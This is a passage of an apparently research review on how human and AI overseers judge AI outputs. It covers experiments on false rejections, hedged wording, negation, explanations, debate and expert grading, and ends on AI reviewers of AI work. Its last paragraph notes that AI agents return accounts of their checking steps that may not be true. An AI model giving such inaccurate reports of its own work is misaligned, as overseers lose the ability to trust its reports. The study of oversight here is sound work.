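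When the results agree, double counting makes people too sure of the shared conclusion. It could also cause false rejections when a person disagrees with the AI. For example, a physician may suspect an infection because of the patient's history, while the AI, which has weighed the same history along with much else, finds an infection unlikely. If the physician then treats the history as fresh evidence against the AI's result, the history counts twice in favour of an infection, and the physician may overrule a correct output. Overlap may also justify some of the caution in the first part of the experiment, because the written cases included details, such as age and current prescriptions, that the AI might have used too. A physician who thought so would have been right to give the AI less weight than the dipstick. But the physicians took no notice of an overlap printed on every screen, so they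 probably did not work out an unstated one.

Private information can justify overruling even a much more accurate AI. A physician, for example, may notice something in the examination room that is not in the records. Suppose the person with 70% accuracy has such information on two questions in seven, and is right 95% of the time on those and 60% of the time on the rest. The AI is right 90% of the time on both kinds. When the two disagree, the AI is right only 32% of the time on the first kind and 86% of the time on the second. If the person overrules the AI only on the first kind, the final accuracy is 91.4%, compared with 90% for the AI alone. The person will still reject some correct answers, but will correct more errors than they introduce.

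All this depends on people knowing when their information is good, and the fact-checkers were poor at judging that. 16% of the statements they called definitely true were false, and 29% of those they called definitely false were true. People who had not looked anything up were the worst calibrated. An organisation could test its own overseers by counting how often they were right when they were sure the AI was wrong. It would need to keep the outputs they rejected and find out later which were correct.

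## How wording, negation and stated confidence affect human overseers

The physicians and fact-checkers in the last section overruled correct outputs because of what they believed about the AI or about themselves. Wording can also lead an overseer to reject a correct output. For example, a reviewer might approve "The contract expires in May" and reject "The contract probably expires in May", although both are correct and based on the same evidence.

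To test whether wording affects an overseer's verdict, an experimenter changes the wording of an output, keeps its meaning and correctness fixed, and sees whether the verdict changes. If it does, the overseer is reacting to a surface feature, a property of the presentation that can change without changing the content. The test needs both correct and flawed outputs. A wording that makes people reject more of both has lowered their criterion (c), while one that makes them reject more correct outputs and fewer flawed ones has lowered their sensitivity (d').

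It is difficult to change how confident an output sounds without changing its meaning. If an AI writes "probably" mainly when it is likely to be wrong, the word is evidence of error, and an overseer has good reason to reject more of those outputs. An experimenter can remove this information by assigning the expressions of confidence at random, so that confident outputs are right no more often than hesitant ones.

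### Confident accusations from a lie detector

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, used a fictitious AI lie detector. Their 373 participants each read ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or a missed deadline, half of them deceptive, and judged whether each was truthful. Some participants read that the detector was right 54% of the time and others 89%, and the verdicts they saw matched the stated accuracy. The detector and the participants both gave their judgments on a scale from −50 (deceptive) to +50 (truthful). The distance of the detector's verdict from zero showed its confidence, in five bands from "indecisive" (0–9) to "very confident" (40–50).

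As the 89% detector's confidence rose, people's ratings moved further from the detector's, especially when its verdict was "deceptive". Loconte and colleagues had expected the opposite. On average, people rated accounts with a "deceptive" verdict 19.4 points more truthful than the detector did, and accounts with a "truthful" verdict 5.3 points more deceptive. The two averages differ by 0.55 standard deviations.

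Between the lowest and highest confidence bands, the average departure from an accusation grew by 26 points (0.63 standard deviations). For "truthful" verdicts, the average moved 25 points (0.55 standard deviations) in the opposite direction. Loconte and colleagues also measured the size of the departures regardless of direction. It grew significantly with confidence for accusations, by 13 points (0.41 standard deviations), but not for "truthful" verdicts. People also departed further from the 54% detector than from the 89% one, by 4.4 points (0.24 standard deviations).

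Involving people did not significantly improve either detector's performance. Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen truthful account gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 89% detector scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people had given their own ratings. The 54% detector scored 0.54 alone and 0.57 with people, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.06).

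Loconte and colleagues infer from the fall to 0.76 that people reversed some verdicts rather than only softening them. The arithmetic supports this. If nobody had crossed the midpoint, every truthful account with a correct verdict would still have ranked above every lie with a correct verdict. Those pairs make up 79% of the total (0.89 × 0.89), and some of the other pairs would also have been in the right order, so the figure would have stayed above 0.79. Because performance fell, more of the reversals were probably false rejections than corrections.

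### Distance from a confident verdict

The growing distance does not show that confidence put people off, because it would also appear if they ignored the detector. A participant who rated every account +10 would be 14.5 points away from an indecisive accusation at −4.5 and 55 points away from a very confident one at −45.

People's final ratings are more informative. Each approximate value below is the midpoint of a confidence band plus the average departure that Loconte and colleagues report.

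| Detector's confidence | "Deceptive", 54% detector | "Deceptive", 89% detector | "Truthful", 54% detector | "Truthful", 89% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | +1 | +3 | +11 | +13 |
| Poorly confident | +1 | −3 | +15 | +19 |
| Moderately confident | −3 | −10 | +14 | +21 |
| Confident | −7 | −9 | +22 | +26 |
| Very confident | −6 | −19 | +22 | +30 |

As the 89% accurate detector's confidence rose, people's ratings generally moved toward its verdict, for both accusations and "truthful" verdicts, though not by the full length of the scale. Accusations from the 54% accurate detector hardly moved ratings from the midpoint, which was sensible because that detector was barely better than a coin toss.

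The experimenters had assigned confidence at random, so the 89% detector's indecisive verdicts were right as often as its very confident ones. On a scale where −50 means certain deception and 0 means an even chance, the ideal response to any verdict of deception from this detector was about −39. People came closest after very confident verdicts (−19) and were furthest away after indecisive ones (+3). They could not have known that the confidence was uninformative, and it was reasonable of them to take low confidence as a warning. But the result is nearly the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Loconte and colleagues do not report how often people reversed a verdict in each confidence band, so the experiment doesn't establish that confidence increases false rejections.

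### Why accusations persuaded people less

Loconte and colleagues offer several explanations for the resistance to accusations, including overconfidence, which the last section covered as a general cause. Participants who thought they were better than the detector departed from it further (a correlation of 0.34), and on average even those with the 89% detector rated themselves slightly above it. However, they gave these ratings after the task, so people who had often overruled the detector may have concluded from this that they were better. Adding the ratings to the statistical analysis left the main results unchanged. Overconfidence may help explain who overrules the detector, but it doesn't explain why people resist accusations more than "truthful" verdicts.

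Another explanation is truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. With that assumption, it would be rational to trust a "truthful" verdict more than an accusation. If someone thinks that only 20% of the accounts are lies, an accusation from an 89% accurate detector has a 67% chance of being right (0.178/0.266), while a "truthful" verdict has a 97% chance (0.712/0.734). Half of the accounts were lies, but the instructions mentioned only that the collection contained both truthful accounts and lies.

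Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation has social consequences. People might then avoid calling an account a lie even when they think it probably is one. The experiment collected only one rating per account, so it can't separate this reluctance from a belief in people's honesty. It also had no group that judged the accounts without a detector, which would have shown how far people leaned towards honesty from the start. The social consequences were also only imaginary, because the accounts' writers faced none and participants earned nothing extra for accuracy. A study could separate the explanations by paying people for accurate probabilities and then asking them separately whether to accuse the writer. It could also use material where a negative verdict accuses nobody, such as whether a photograph shows a real place.

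"Truthful" and "deceptive" differ in content, so the resistance to accusations is not an effect of wording. Nor does it extend to all negative verdicts. The investment experts in the last section gave more weight to the AI's advice against an investment than to its advice in favour, and the Greek teachers corrected the AI's harsh marks less than a colleague's.

### Hedged and assertive messages

The lie detector showed its confidence as a position on a scale, but an AI can also express doubt in words. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such hedges in a puzzle. A person who sees the target pattern tells an AI which piece to place, and the AI picks from 24 similar pieces that the person can't see. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each move, they chose to accept it, ask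 the AI to change it, ask for an explanation or check, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had picked the right piece in about 36% of moves.

Four of the study's five groups, with about 42 people in each, differed only in the text of the AI's messages.

| Message | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 | 0.79 |
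| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| With a description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| With a description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The last two columns are approximate figures derived from the group averages. They count every response except acceptance as a rejection, although a request to check a move is milder than an order to undo it.

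Participants rated how confident the original, assertive messages sounded at 85.5 out of 100, and accepted nearly four in five moves whether or not the AI had picked the right piece. Assertive wording therefore kept false rejections fairly low, but only because people accepted most moves, including wrong ones. The descriptions changed the messages' content as well as their wording, because they gave people something to compare with their instructions.

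Adding hedges is closer to changing the wording alone. The criterion was about 0.14 in both hedged groups, compared with 0.49 for the description without hedges, so people became more willing to reject by about the same amount in both groups. Sensitivity rose when the hedges marked only wrong moves and fell when they followed the model's own uncertainty.

For one group, the researchers hedged only wrong moves, which requires already knowing the answers. For the other hedged group, they asked the model in a separate call how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the right one, and added a hedge when the probabilities were spread widely enough across the pieces. This hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. Because the hedges carried almost no information about correctness, this group is a fairly good test of the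 effect of the wording itself.

People accepted the 13 correct moves 49% of the time with a hedge and 87% of the time without one. For correct moves that had no hedge in either group, acceptance was similar (72% and 69%). This is the most direct evidence here that a hedge can cause false rejections, but it is weak. Poelitz and colleagues present the figures for the 13 moves as descriptive only. Across all correct moves, acceptance was 18 percentage points lower than in the group that saw descriptions alone, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

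The smaller fall in the group with well-placed hedges, from 78.6% to 73.7%, was not significant either. No correct message in that group contained a hedge, so the fall can't show how hedging a correct message affects its acceptance. At most, it could show that hedges in other messages made people warier of the AI in general. The gap between acceptance of correct and wrong moves was significantly larger, by 27 percentage points, in the group with well-placed hedges than in the other hedged group.

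In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges such as "I'm not sure" also made people agree with an AI's answers less often, but they made people's own answers more accurate. This suggests that the hedges prevented more false acceptances than they caused false rejections. Other experiments that Poelitz and colleagues review found that people accept recommendations more often when the displayed confidence is high, as the final ratings in the lie-detector experiment would suggest. People's experience of an AI's accuracy seems to matter more than the confidence it states, so hedges may have less effect as an overseer gets to know the system.

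Hedges would help more if models could reliably flag their own errors. Poelitz and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5.5 from April 2026. Adding look-alike pieces made the models much less accurate but hardly changed their stated uncertainty, because they often shifted their confidence to a wrong piece instead of spreading it over the candidates. Hedging the more uncertain half of GPT-5.5's moves would mark 68% of the wrong ones but also 41% of the correct ones.

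If people reacted to these hedges as they did to GPT-4.1's, out of 100 moves, 67 of them correct, they would reject about ten more correct moves (67 × 0.41 × 0.37) and four more wrong ones (33 × 0.68 × 0.16). This estimate is rough because it relies on reactions to those 13 correct moves, and a newer model might place its hedges better.

### Negative verdicts, negated sentences and reports of absence

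The lie detector's verdict of "deceptive" is negative, but the word contains no grammatical negation. The following examples are easy to confuse, although they require different things of an overseer.

| Example | What it is | What the overseer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| "This claim is false." | A negative verdict | Whether the claim is in fact false |
| "This claim is not inaccurate." | A grammatical negation | That the verdict is favourable |
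| "No source contradicts this claim." | A report of absence | How likely the search was to find a contradiction |

Psychologists have studied grammatical negation since the 1950s. Peter Wason, one of the first, had people complete sentences such as "__ is not an odd number", as Evans and Johnson-Laird recount in *Peter Wason (1924–2003)* (2003). People took longer over negative sentences than affirmative ones. Those who could describe their method had either read "not odd" as "even" or ignored the "not" and then inverted their answer. In a later experiment with Sheila Jones, people judged affirmative sentences faster when they were true, but negative sentences faster when they were false.

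In 1972, Clark and Chase proposed a step-by-step model that accounts for this pattern, which Cheng and Huang (1980) summarise in *The process of verifying affirmative and negative sentences against pictures*. The reader starts with the answer "true" and compares the sentence, ignoring any "not", with the picture. If they don't match, the answer flips. The reader then checks whether the sentence and the picture are both affirmative. The picture always is, so a negative sentence flips the answer. Each flip takes time, and the model also assumes that negative sentences take longer to read.

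Cheng and Huang tested 30 students in Taiwan, using Chinese sentences about coloured dots. The table shows how the model applies to their sentences and gives the error rates when the four sentence types appeared in mixed order.

| Sentence | Dots | Core | Polarity | Correct answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "These dots are red" | Red | Match | Match | True | 2.9% |
| "These dots are red" | Green | Mismatch, flip to false | Match | False | 4.5% |
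| "These dots aren't red" | Red | Match | Mismatch, flip to false | False | 11.0% |
| "These dots aren't red" | Green | Mismatch, flip to false | Mismatch, flip to true | True | 14.5% |

The students wrongly rejected 2.9% of the true affirmative sentences and 14.5% of the true negative ones. They also wrongly accepted more false sentences when these were negative. Treating "false" as a rejection gives a d' of about 3.6 for affirmative sentences and 2.3 for negative ones, with a criterion close to zero in both cases. Negation therefore acts differently from a hedge, because it makes people worse at telling true from false but no more suspicious overall.

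Cheng and Huang dispute the model's assumption that both flips are the same mental operation. In their data, a mismatch in the core caused few extra errors, while negation caused many. They attribute the negation errors to the effort of suppressing the first response that comes to mind. Students made fewer errors on negative sentences when they knew in advance that the whole block would be negative (7.1% for false sentences and 9.2% for true ones), but these rates were still about three times those for affirmative sentences.

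People don't always check a negative statement by judging the positive one first. In *Verifying Negative Sentences* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021), people saw a picture of, for instance, a peeled apple and an unpeeled banana, and checked an answer to a question. After the question "Is the apple peeled?", the response times suggested that many people judged the positive statement first and then reversed the result. After "Which one isn't peeled?", the same people seemed to check the negative statement directly. People judged 96% of the affirmative answers and 88% of the negative ones correctly, and the choice of question made no significant difference to accuracy.

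The direct route also seems easier when the negation leaves only one possibility. "The door is not closed" means that the door is open, while "The coat is not red" means that it could be any other colour. Expectations matter too. Wason found that people completed "Circle No. 7 is not red" faster when all the other circles were red, so that the sentence corrected a likely mistake. Researchers still disagree about why negation and truth interact as they do. An overview of the field, *The Processing of Negation and Polarity*, describes the evidence as inconclusive.

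### Reading a negated claim step by step

Suppose an AI checks the claim "The recall does not cover the 2019 model". It gives the verdict "True" and cites as evidence "The manufacturer's notice does not list the 2019 model". The notice is a complete list, so the verdict is correct. An overseer who takes the detour might proceed as follows:

1. Remove the "not" from the claim, which leaves "The recall covers the 2019 model".
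2. Read the evidence. The notice does not list the model, so the positive statement is false.
3. Put the "not" back. The positive statement is false, so the original claim is true.
4. Compare this with the AI's verdict. Both are "true", so accept the output.

An overseer who forgets step 3 gets the answer "false", sees the AI's verdict of "True" and rejects a correct output. The same happens if the overseer overlooks the "not" in the evidence at step 2 but remembers to reverse the answer at step 3. Making both mistakes leads to the right decision by accident. If the AI's verdict were wrong, either mistake alone would make the overseer accept it, which fits the drop in sensitivity in the experiment with dots.

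If an overseer misses each reversal with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of ending up with the wrong sign after n reversals is the chance of missing an odd number of them:

P(wrong sign) = [1 − (1 − 2e)ⁿ] / 2

With e at 5%, two reversals give a 9.5% chance of error. If the AI writes "The claim is not inaccurate" instead of "True", "not" and "in-" add two more reversals, and the chance rises to 17.2%. Real error rates will differ, because people tend to treat familiar phrases as a unit and someone who misses one negation may be more likely to miss the next.

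Applying these psycholinguistic findings to overseers of AI is an inference. The participants judged dots and fruit, not AI outputs, and answered as fast as they could, whereas overseers can often reread a sentence. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, negative sentences took no longer to verify than affirmative ones when people saw the sentence five seconds before the picture. But AI outputs can contain several negations at once, about matters that are harder to picture than a peeled banana. A direct test could give some overseers the recall example unchanged and others the version "The 2019 model is exempt from the recall. True. The manufacturer's notice omits the 2019 model." Both versions have the same meaning and correct decision, so any difference in rejections would come from the wording.

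The example also reports an absence, which is that the notice does not mention the 2019 model. This supports the claim only because the notice lists every model in the recall. Similarly, a sentence such as "No source contradicts this claim" gives more support the more thorough the search was. Let s be the chance that the search would have found a contradiction if the claim were false, and assume that nobody contradicts true claims. Finding no contradiction then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 1/(1 − s). If the odds were even at first, the probability that the claim is true rises to 91% when s is 90%, but only to 56% when s is 20%.

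"No source contradicts this claim" and "No source confirms this claim" can both be true, such as when nobody has written about the subject. An overseer who reads only the second sentence may take it as evidence against the claim, although it might mean only that the AI hardly looked. The overseer needs to know where the AI searched and what a thorough search would have found, and rewording the sentence can't supply that information.

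## How the evidence and explanations shown to human overseers affect rejection

An interface can show overseers the searches an AI ran and the passages it found, as well as its reasoning, verdict and confidence. Overseers who can see why an answer is right have less reason to reject it, but AI systems also produce explanations for their wrong answers, and these can be just as convincing.

### Explanations and the acceptance of wrong answers

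In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved puzzles with the help of an AI's predictions. One group also saw explanations written by a language model, and another saw the probabilities behind the predictions. People who saw explanations made fewer false rejections but more false acceptances. They agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct predictions and recovered from 16.2% of its errors, compared with 75.8% and 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups that had AI help.

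*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that explanations reduced false rejections, raising the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. They may instead have made people more willing to accept any advice.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

The most detailed comparison of displays is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences from answers that the chatbot Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the answer key.

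The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs found a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

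The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individuals working without it and 80.6% for a majority vote of those individuals. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore passed these 280 sentences to people and let the AI decide the other 1,638, on which it was right about 92% of the time. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The same kind of division worked best for the Wikipedia statements in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The 89.3% may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

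They then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Ten separate groups, with about 72 people each, saw different displays:

- One group had no AI assistance.
- One saw the AI's search queries and results.
- One saw the search results and the quotes that the AI had selected as evidence.
- Six saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence.
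- One saw a debate, in which one full AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was inaccurate.

Everyone could also do their own research online, and the displays warned that the AI's material might be misleading. On the 280 sentences, unaided people were right 67.3% of the time. The display with search results and evidence raised this to 73.3%, the only significant difference. People were right 68.7% of the time with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate.

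The averages hide large effects in opposite directions, which appear when the sentences are split by whether the AI's own verdict was right.

| Display | People's accuracy where the AI was right | People's accuracy where the AI was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

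The 45% follows from this group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. The figures in the last two columns are also derived from the averages. In those columns, a final answer that differs from the AI's verdict counts as a rejection, even for groups that did not see the verdict. The figures are approximate, partly because Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as an error.

Adding the reasoning and verdicts halved people's errors where the AI was right, from about 29% to 14%, but raised their errors where it was wrong from about 39% to 55%. Most of this change was in the criterion, so people mainly became more willing to go along with the AI. Showing only search results and evidence removed fewer errors where the AI was right, but did no measurable harm where it was wrong. It also raised sensitivity, the ability to tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones, by more. Where the AI was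 wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, but this change was not significant and the data are also compatible with a small loss.

The AI's verdict seems to do the most harm when shown with something that supports it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict with either its reasoning or its confidence did significantly worse than the unaided group, but people who saw the verdict alone did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI's search results and quotes may be sound even when its conclusion is wrong, so a person who sees only the quotes can draw a better conclusion from them.

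Which display works best depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on a share *a* of the sentences, the figures in the table give the following accuracies:

evidence only = 79.3*a* + 64(1 − *a*)

evidence, reasoning and verdicts = 86*a* + 45(1 − *a*)

The fuller display gives higher accuracy once the AI is right about more than 74% of the sentences, but above about 76%, the AI alone does better than people with either display. So if both kinds of error matter equally, showing people everything is the best choice only within this narrow range. These thresholds are rough, since people would probably find the sentences easier in a set where the AI is right more often. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays beat evidence alone when the AI was more confident. But using them in those cases did not improve the combined result, probably because the AI was still more accurate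 than the people it was helping.

### What the study counts as under-reliance

Jain and colleagues define under-reliance as how often a person gives the wrong answer when the AI has the right one. This counts every such error, including those that people would have made without the AI. The unaided group, which had no AI to rely on, would have under-relied in 28.7% of cases by this measure.

The evidence-only group's 20.7% error rate also can't be a rate of overruling the AI, because this group never saw a verdict. Some of these people may have distrusted the quotes, but others may have misread them or missed the relevant one. The 14% error rate in the group that saw reasoning and verdicts is much closer to a false rejection rate, since these people saw the correct verdict. If nobody in that group abandoned a right answer because of the AI, they still made about half of the errors they would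 have made alone (14 out of 28.7).

The definition of over-reliance is stricter than that of under-reliance because it compares people's errors with those of the unaided group. Jain and colleagues write that debate increased under-reliance, but the same comparison does not support this. People who saw the debate did not do significantly worse than unaided people on sentences that the AI had right. Debate failed to prevent errors that people also made without help, and there is no good evidence that it caused new ones.

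Each person in this study answered only once. Recording a first answer as well, as Schemmer and colleagues did, would have separated the errors people started with from those they made later, but it might also have anchored people to that first answer.

### When assistance stopped helping

To see how well people and the AI could do together, Jain and colleagues ran the evidence display again with 264 people, enough for majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. With the AI deciding the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided people handled the uncertain sentences and 87.7% for the AI alone.

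Part of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice. The 89.3% figure was based on ratings from the first wave of the study, while the 264 people could include anyone who had taken part since. In a third wave, with about 471 people per group, unaided individuals got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first wave. When the uncertain sentences were passed to these more practised people, overall accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with the evidence display, which was no longer a significant difference.

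Showing practised people the reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for the unaided group. Jain and colleagues do not split this result by whether the AI was right, but the second wave suggests that people accepted more of the AI's errors. An organisation that tests a display on new staff could therefore misjudge how it will affect experienced staff, or the same people a few months later.

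Some groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right, but this did not significantly raise overall accuracy or prevent over-reliance on the reasoning and verdicts. People also took longer with every display than they did unaided, and longest with search results. The evidence display's six-point advantage in the second wave therefore required extra time, which counts against the display once people can do as well alone.

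### Explanations when evidence is a click away

Explanations don't always change how often people accept an AI's answers. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw only the verdict and a confidence figure. People then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

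| Explanation | Correct predictions used | Wrong predictions used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, and sensitivity works out at about 1.0 in all three. Warren and colleagues think that access to the evidence may have kept the explanations from misleading people. This is plausible, because 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than usually follow links to outside sources. However, every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't confirm this. The explanations also seem to have replaced some of the reading. In the group without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two.

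People declined to use about 27% of the correct predictions, but this overstates how many they rejected. "Do more research" could mean that they thought the AI was wrong or just that they wanted more information. Participants also never had to do the research they asked for, so asking for it made no extra work for them. In a real fact-checking office, the research would take up someone's time, and fact-checkers would presumably accept some of the correct predictions eventually.

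### Arguments for both answers

In the DeepMind experiment, showing people a debate with the case for each answer, a natural remedy for one-sided explanations, neither helped them where the AI was right nor hurt them where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that some participants ignored the debate because it had twice as much text as the next longest display. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides. Earlier research they review suggests that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, and here the judges could search the web themselves.

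*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. In the first experiment, 192 people were each given four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. People estimated the probability that each answer was correct, questioned the model freely and then gave a new estimate. Before the conversation, half of them read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer.

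People who read the arguments answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for GPT-3.5 alone. The arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy. But in an analysis Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, the arguments raised accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, with no matching loss on those it had got right. If there was no loss at all, the four-point overall difference would imply a gain of about 16 points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong.

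The arguments still made people less sure of the model's correct answers. On average, a person who started at 50% would have moved to 83% confidence in the model's answer without the arguments, but to only about 74% with them. This difference did not depend significantly on whether the model was right, so the arguments seem to have made people more cautious in general, not better at spotting errors. Accuracy counts only which side of 50% an estimate falls on, so it misses a drop from 83% to 74%. But if an organisation acts on an AI's answer only when its overseer is at least 80% sure, such a drop would lead the overseer to hold back more correct answers.

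The experiment also could not have ruled out a modest increase in false rejections, because each group answered only about 288 questions on which the model had been right, too few to detect a loss of five points reliably. In 20 of the 72 conversations that led people to the right answer despite the model's original error, GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the right answer.

A second opinion can also encourage people to keep a wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions had two AI advisers. When both advisers gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the advisers disagreed and one was right, teams switched to the correct answer only 45% of the time. If one adviser confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other's correct one 64.5% of the time. The advisers probably disagreed more often on hard questions, which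 may explain part of the drop from 82% to 45%.

Debate looks more useful for people who start out with mistaken beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. That study compared judges with their own earlier answers, while the DeepMind study compared judges with people who could do their own research. Both results could be right, since a debate may improve on a judge's first impression without adding anything to an ordinary web search.

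### Suggestions for checking the AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues' second experiment used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and gave people much more time. 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions. They read the answer and argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. For a question about the best Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", for instance, the list suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two candidate words for crying.

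The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. When GPT-4 was right, people who saw the lists shifted their confidence towards its answer less than people who didn't. When it was wrong, both groups shifted towards its answer by about the same amount.

One possible reason is that many suggestions were poor. Experts thought that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. A person who follows an unhelpful suggestion and finds nothing may doubt the answer as a result. The harm also appeared only among the first 67 participants. It did not appear among the later 39, who had clearer instructions and earned $15 for each correct answer, but a real effect could easily go undetected in a group this small.

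After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when these were wrong, so false rejection was not the main problem in this experiment. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. In the version published in 2026, they caution that their null results apply only to the simple procedures and settings they tested. Newer models may also write better arguments and checklists than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, although their arguments for wrong answers would presumably improve too.

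### How often experts object to correct work

Most of the people in these experiments were not experts in what they were checking, but *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied 12 people with teaching experience who assessed 12 educational videos. An AI system built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first gave their own scores without seeing the AI's. They then saw its scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could change their own. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that Dong and colleagues had replaced some of its scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points.

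If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts objected to 10% of the correct scores and 44% of the 26 planted errors. This gives a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so they needed fairly strong signs of a problem before they objected. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They caught 40% of the scores that were too harsh and 51% of those that were too generous, which is in line with the Greek teachers' reluctance to correct an AI's harsh marks.

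Even a false rejection rate of 10% can mean that most objections are mistaken. Of the 86 scores that Dong and colleagues had left unchanged, six (7%) were more than one point from the reference score. Suppose the AI makes errors at this rate and experts notice them as often as they noticed the planted ones. Out of 1,000 scores, the experts would object to about 31 of the 70 wrong ones and 93 of the 930 correct ones, so three quarters of their objections would be mistaken.

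The actual rate of false rejection may be lower than 10%, however. Dong and colleagues counted an AI score as correct if it was within one point of the reference, so an expert could have good reason to object to a "correct" score. A single researcher also set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which may have biased those scores towards the AI's view. The experts' agreement ratings separated planted errors from correct scores about as well even when the experts' own average scores were used as the reference.

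The experts' stated views of the AI's scores also differed from how they treated their own scores. They changed their own score in 17% of cases where the AI was correct and 21% of cases with a planted error. An expert could therefore agree with the AI's correct score of 4 but leave their own at 2. If a school used only the experts' final scores, it would then overrule a correct output that nobody had objected to. Counting objections would miss such cases, so an organisation that wants to know its false rejection rate also needs to compare the AI's outputs with people's final decisions.

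## Why AI overseers reject correct work

The overseers in the last three sections were people, but AI systems now produce work faster than people can check it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 software developers showing that the time people spent reviewing each proposed change rose by 91% in teams that had widely adopted AI. In one project, a developer submitted as many AI-written changes in three days as they had submitted without AI in the previous three years. Software teams therefore often have a second AI model review each change before they accept it, and other organisations use AI overseers to moderate content or check compliance with rules.

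Some of these overseers reject a large share of correct work while missing hardly any errors, and others do the reverse. Which way an overseer errs depends partly on the model, but also on how the evidence looks, whether the model writes its reasoning before or after its verdict, and how hard the errors are to see.

### Claims of careful checking

AI agents often return an answer with a procedural trace, a written account of the steps the AI says it took, which may not be true. *Beyond Accuracy* tested five AI overseers on 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews and found that a confident "I checked everything" made them more likely to reject an answer, though it might be expected to make them accept bad ones.

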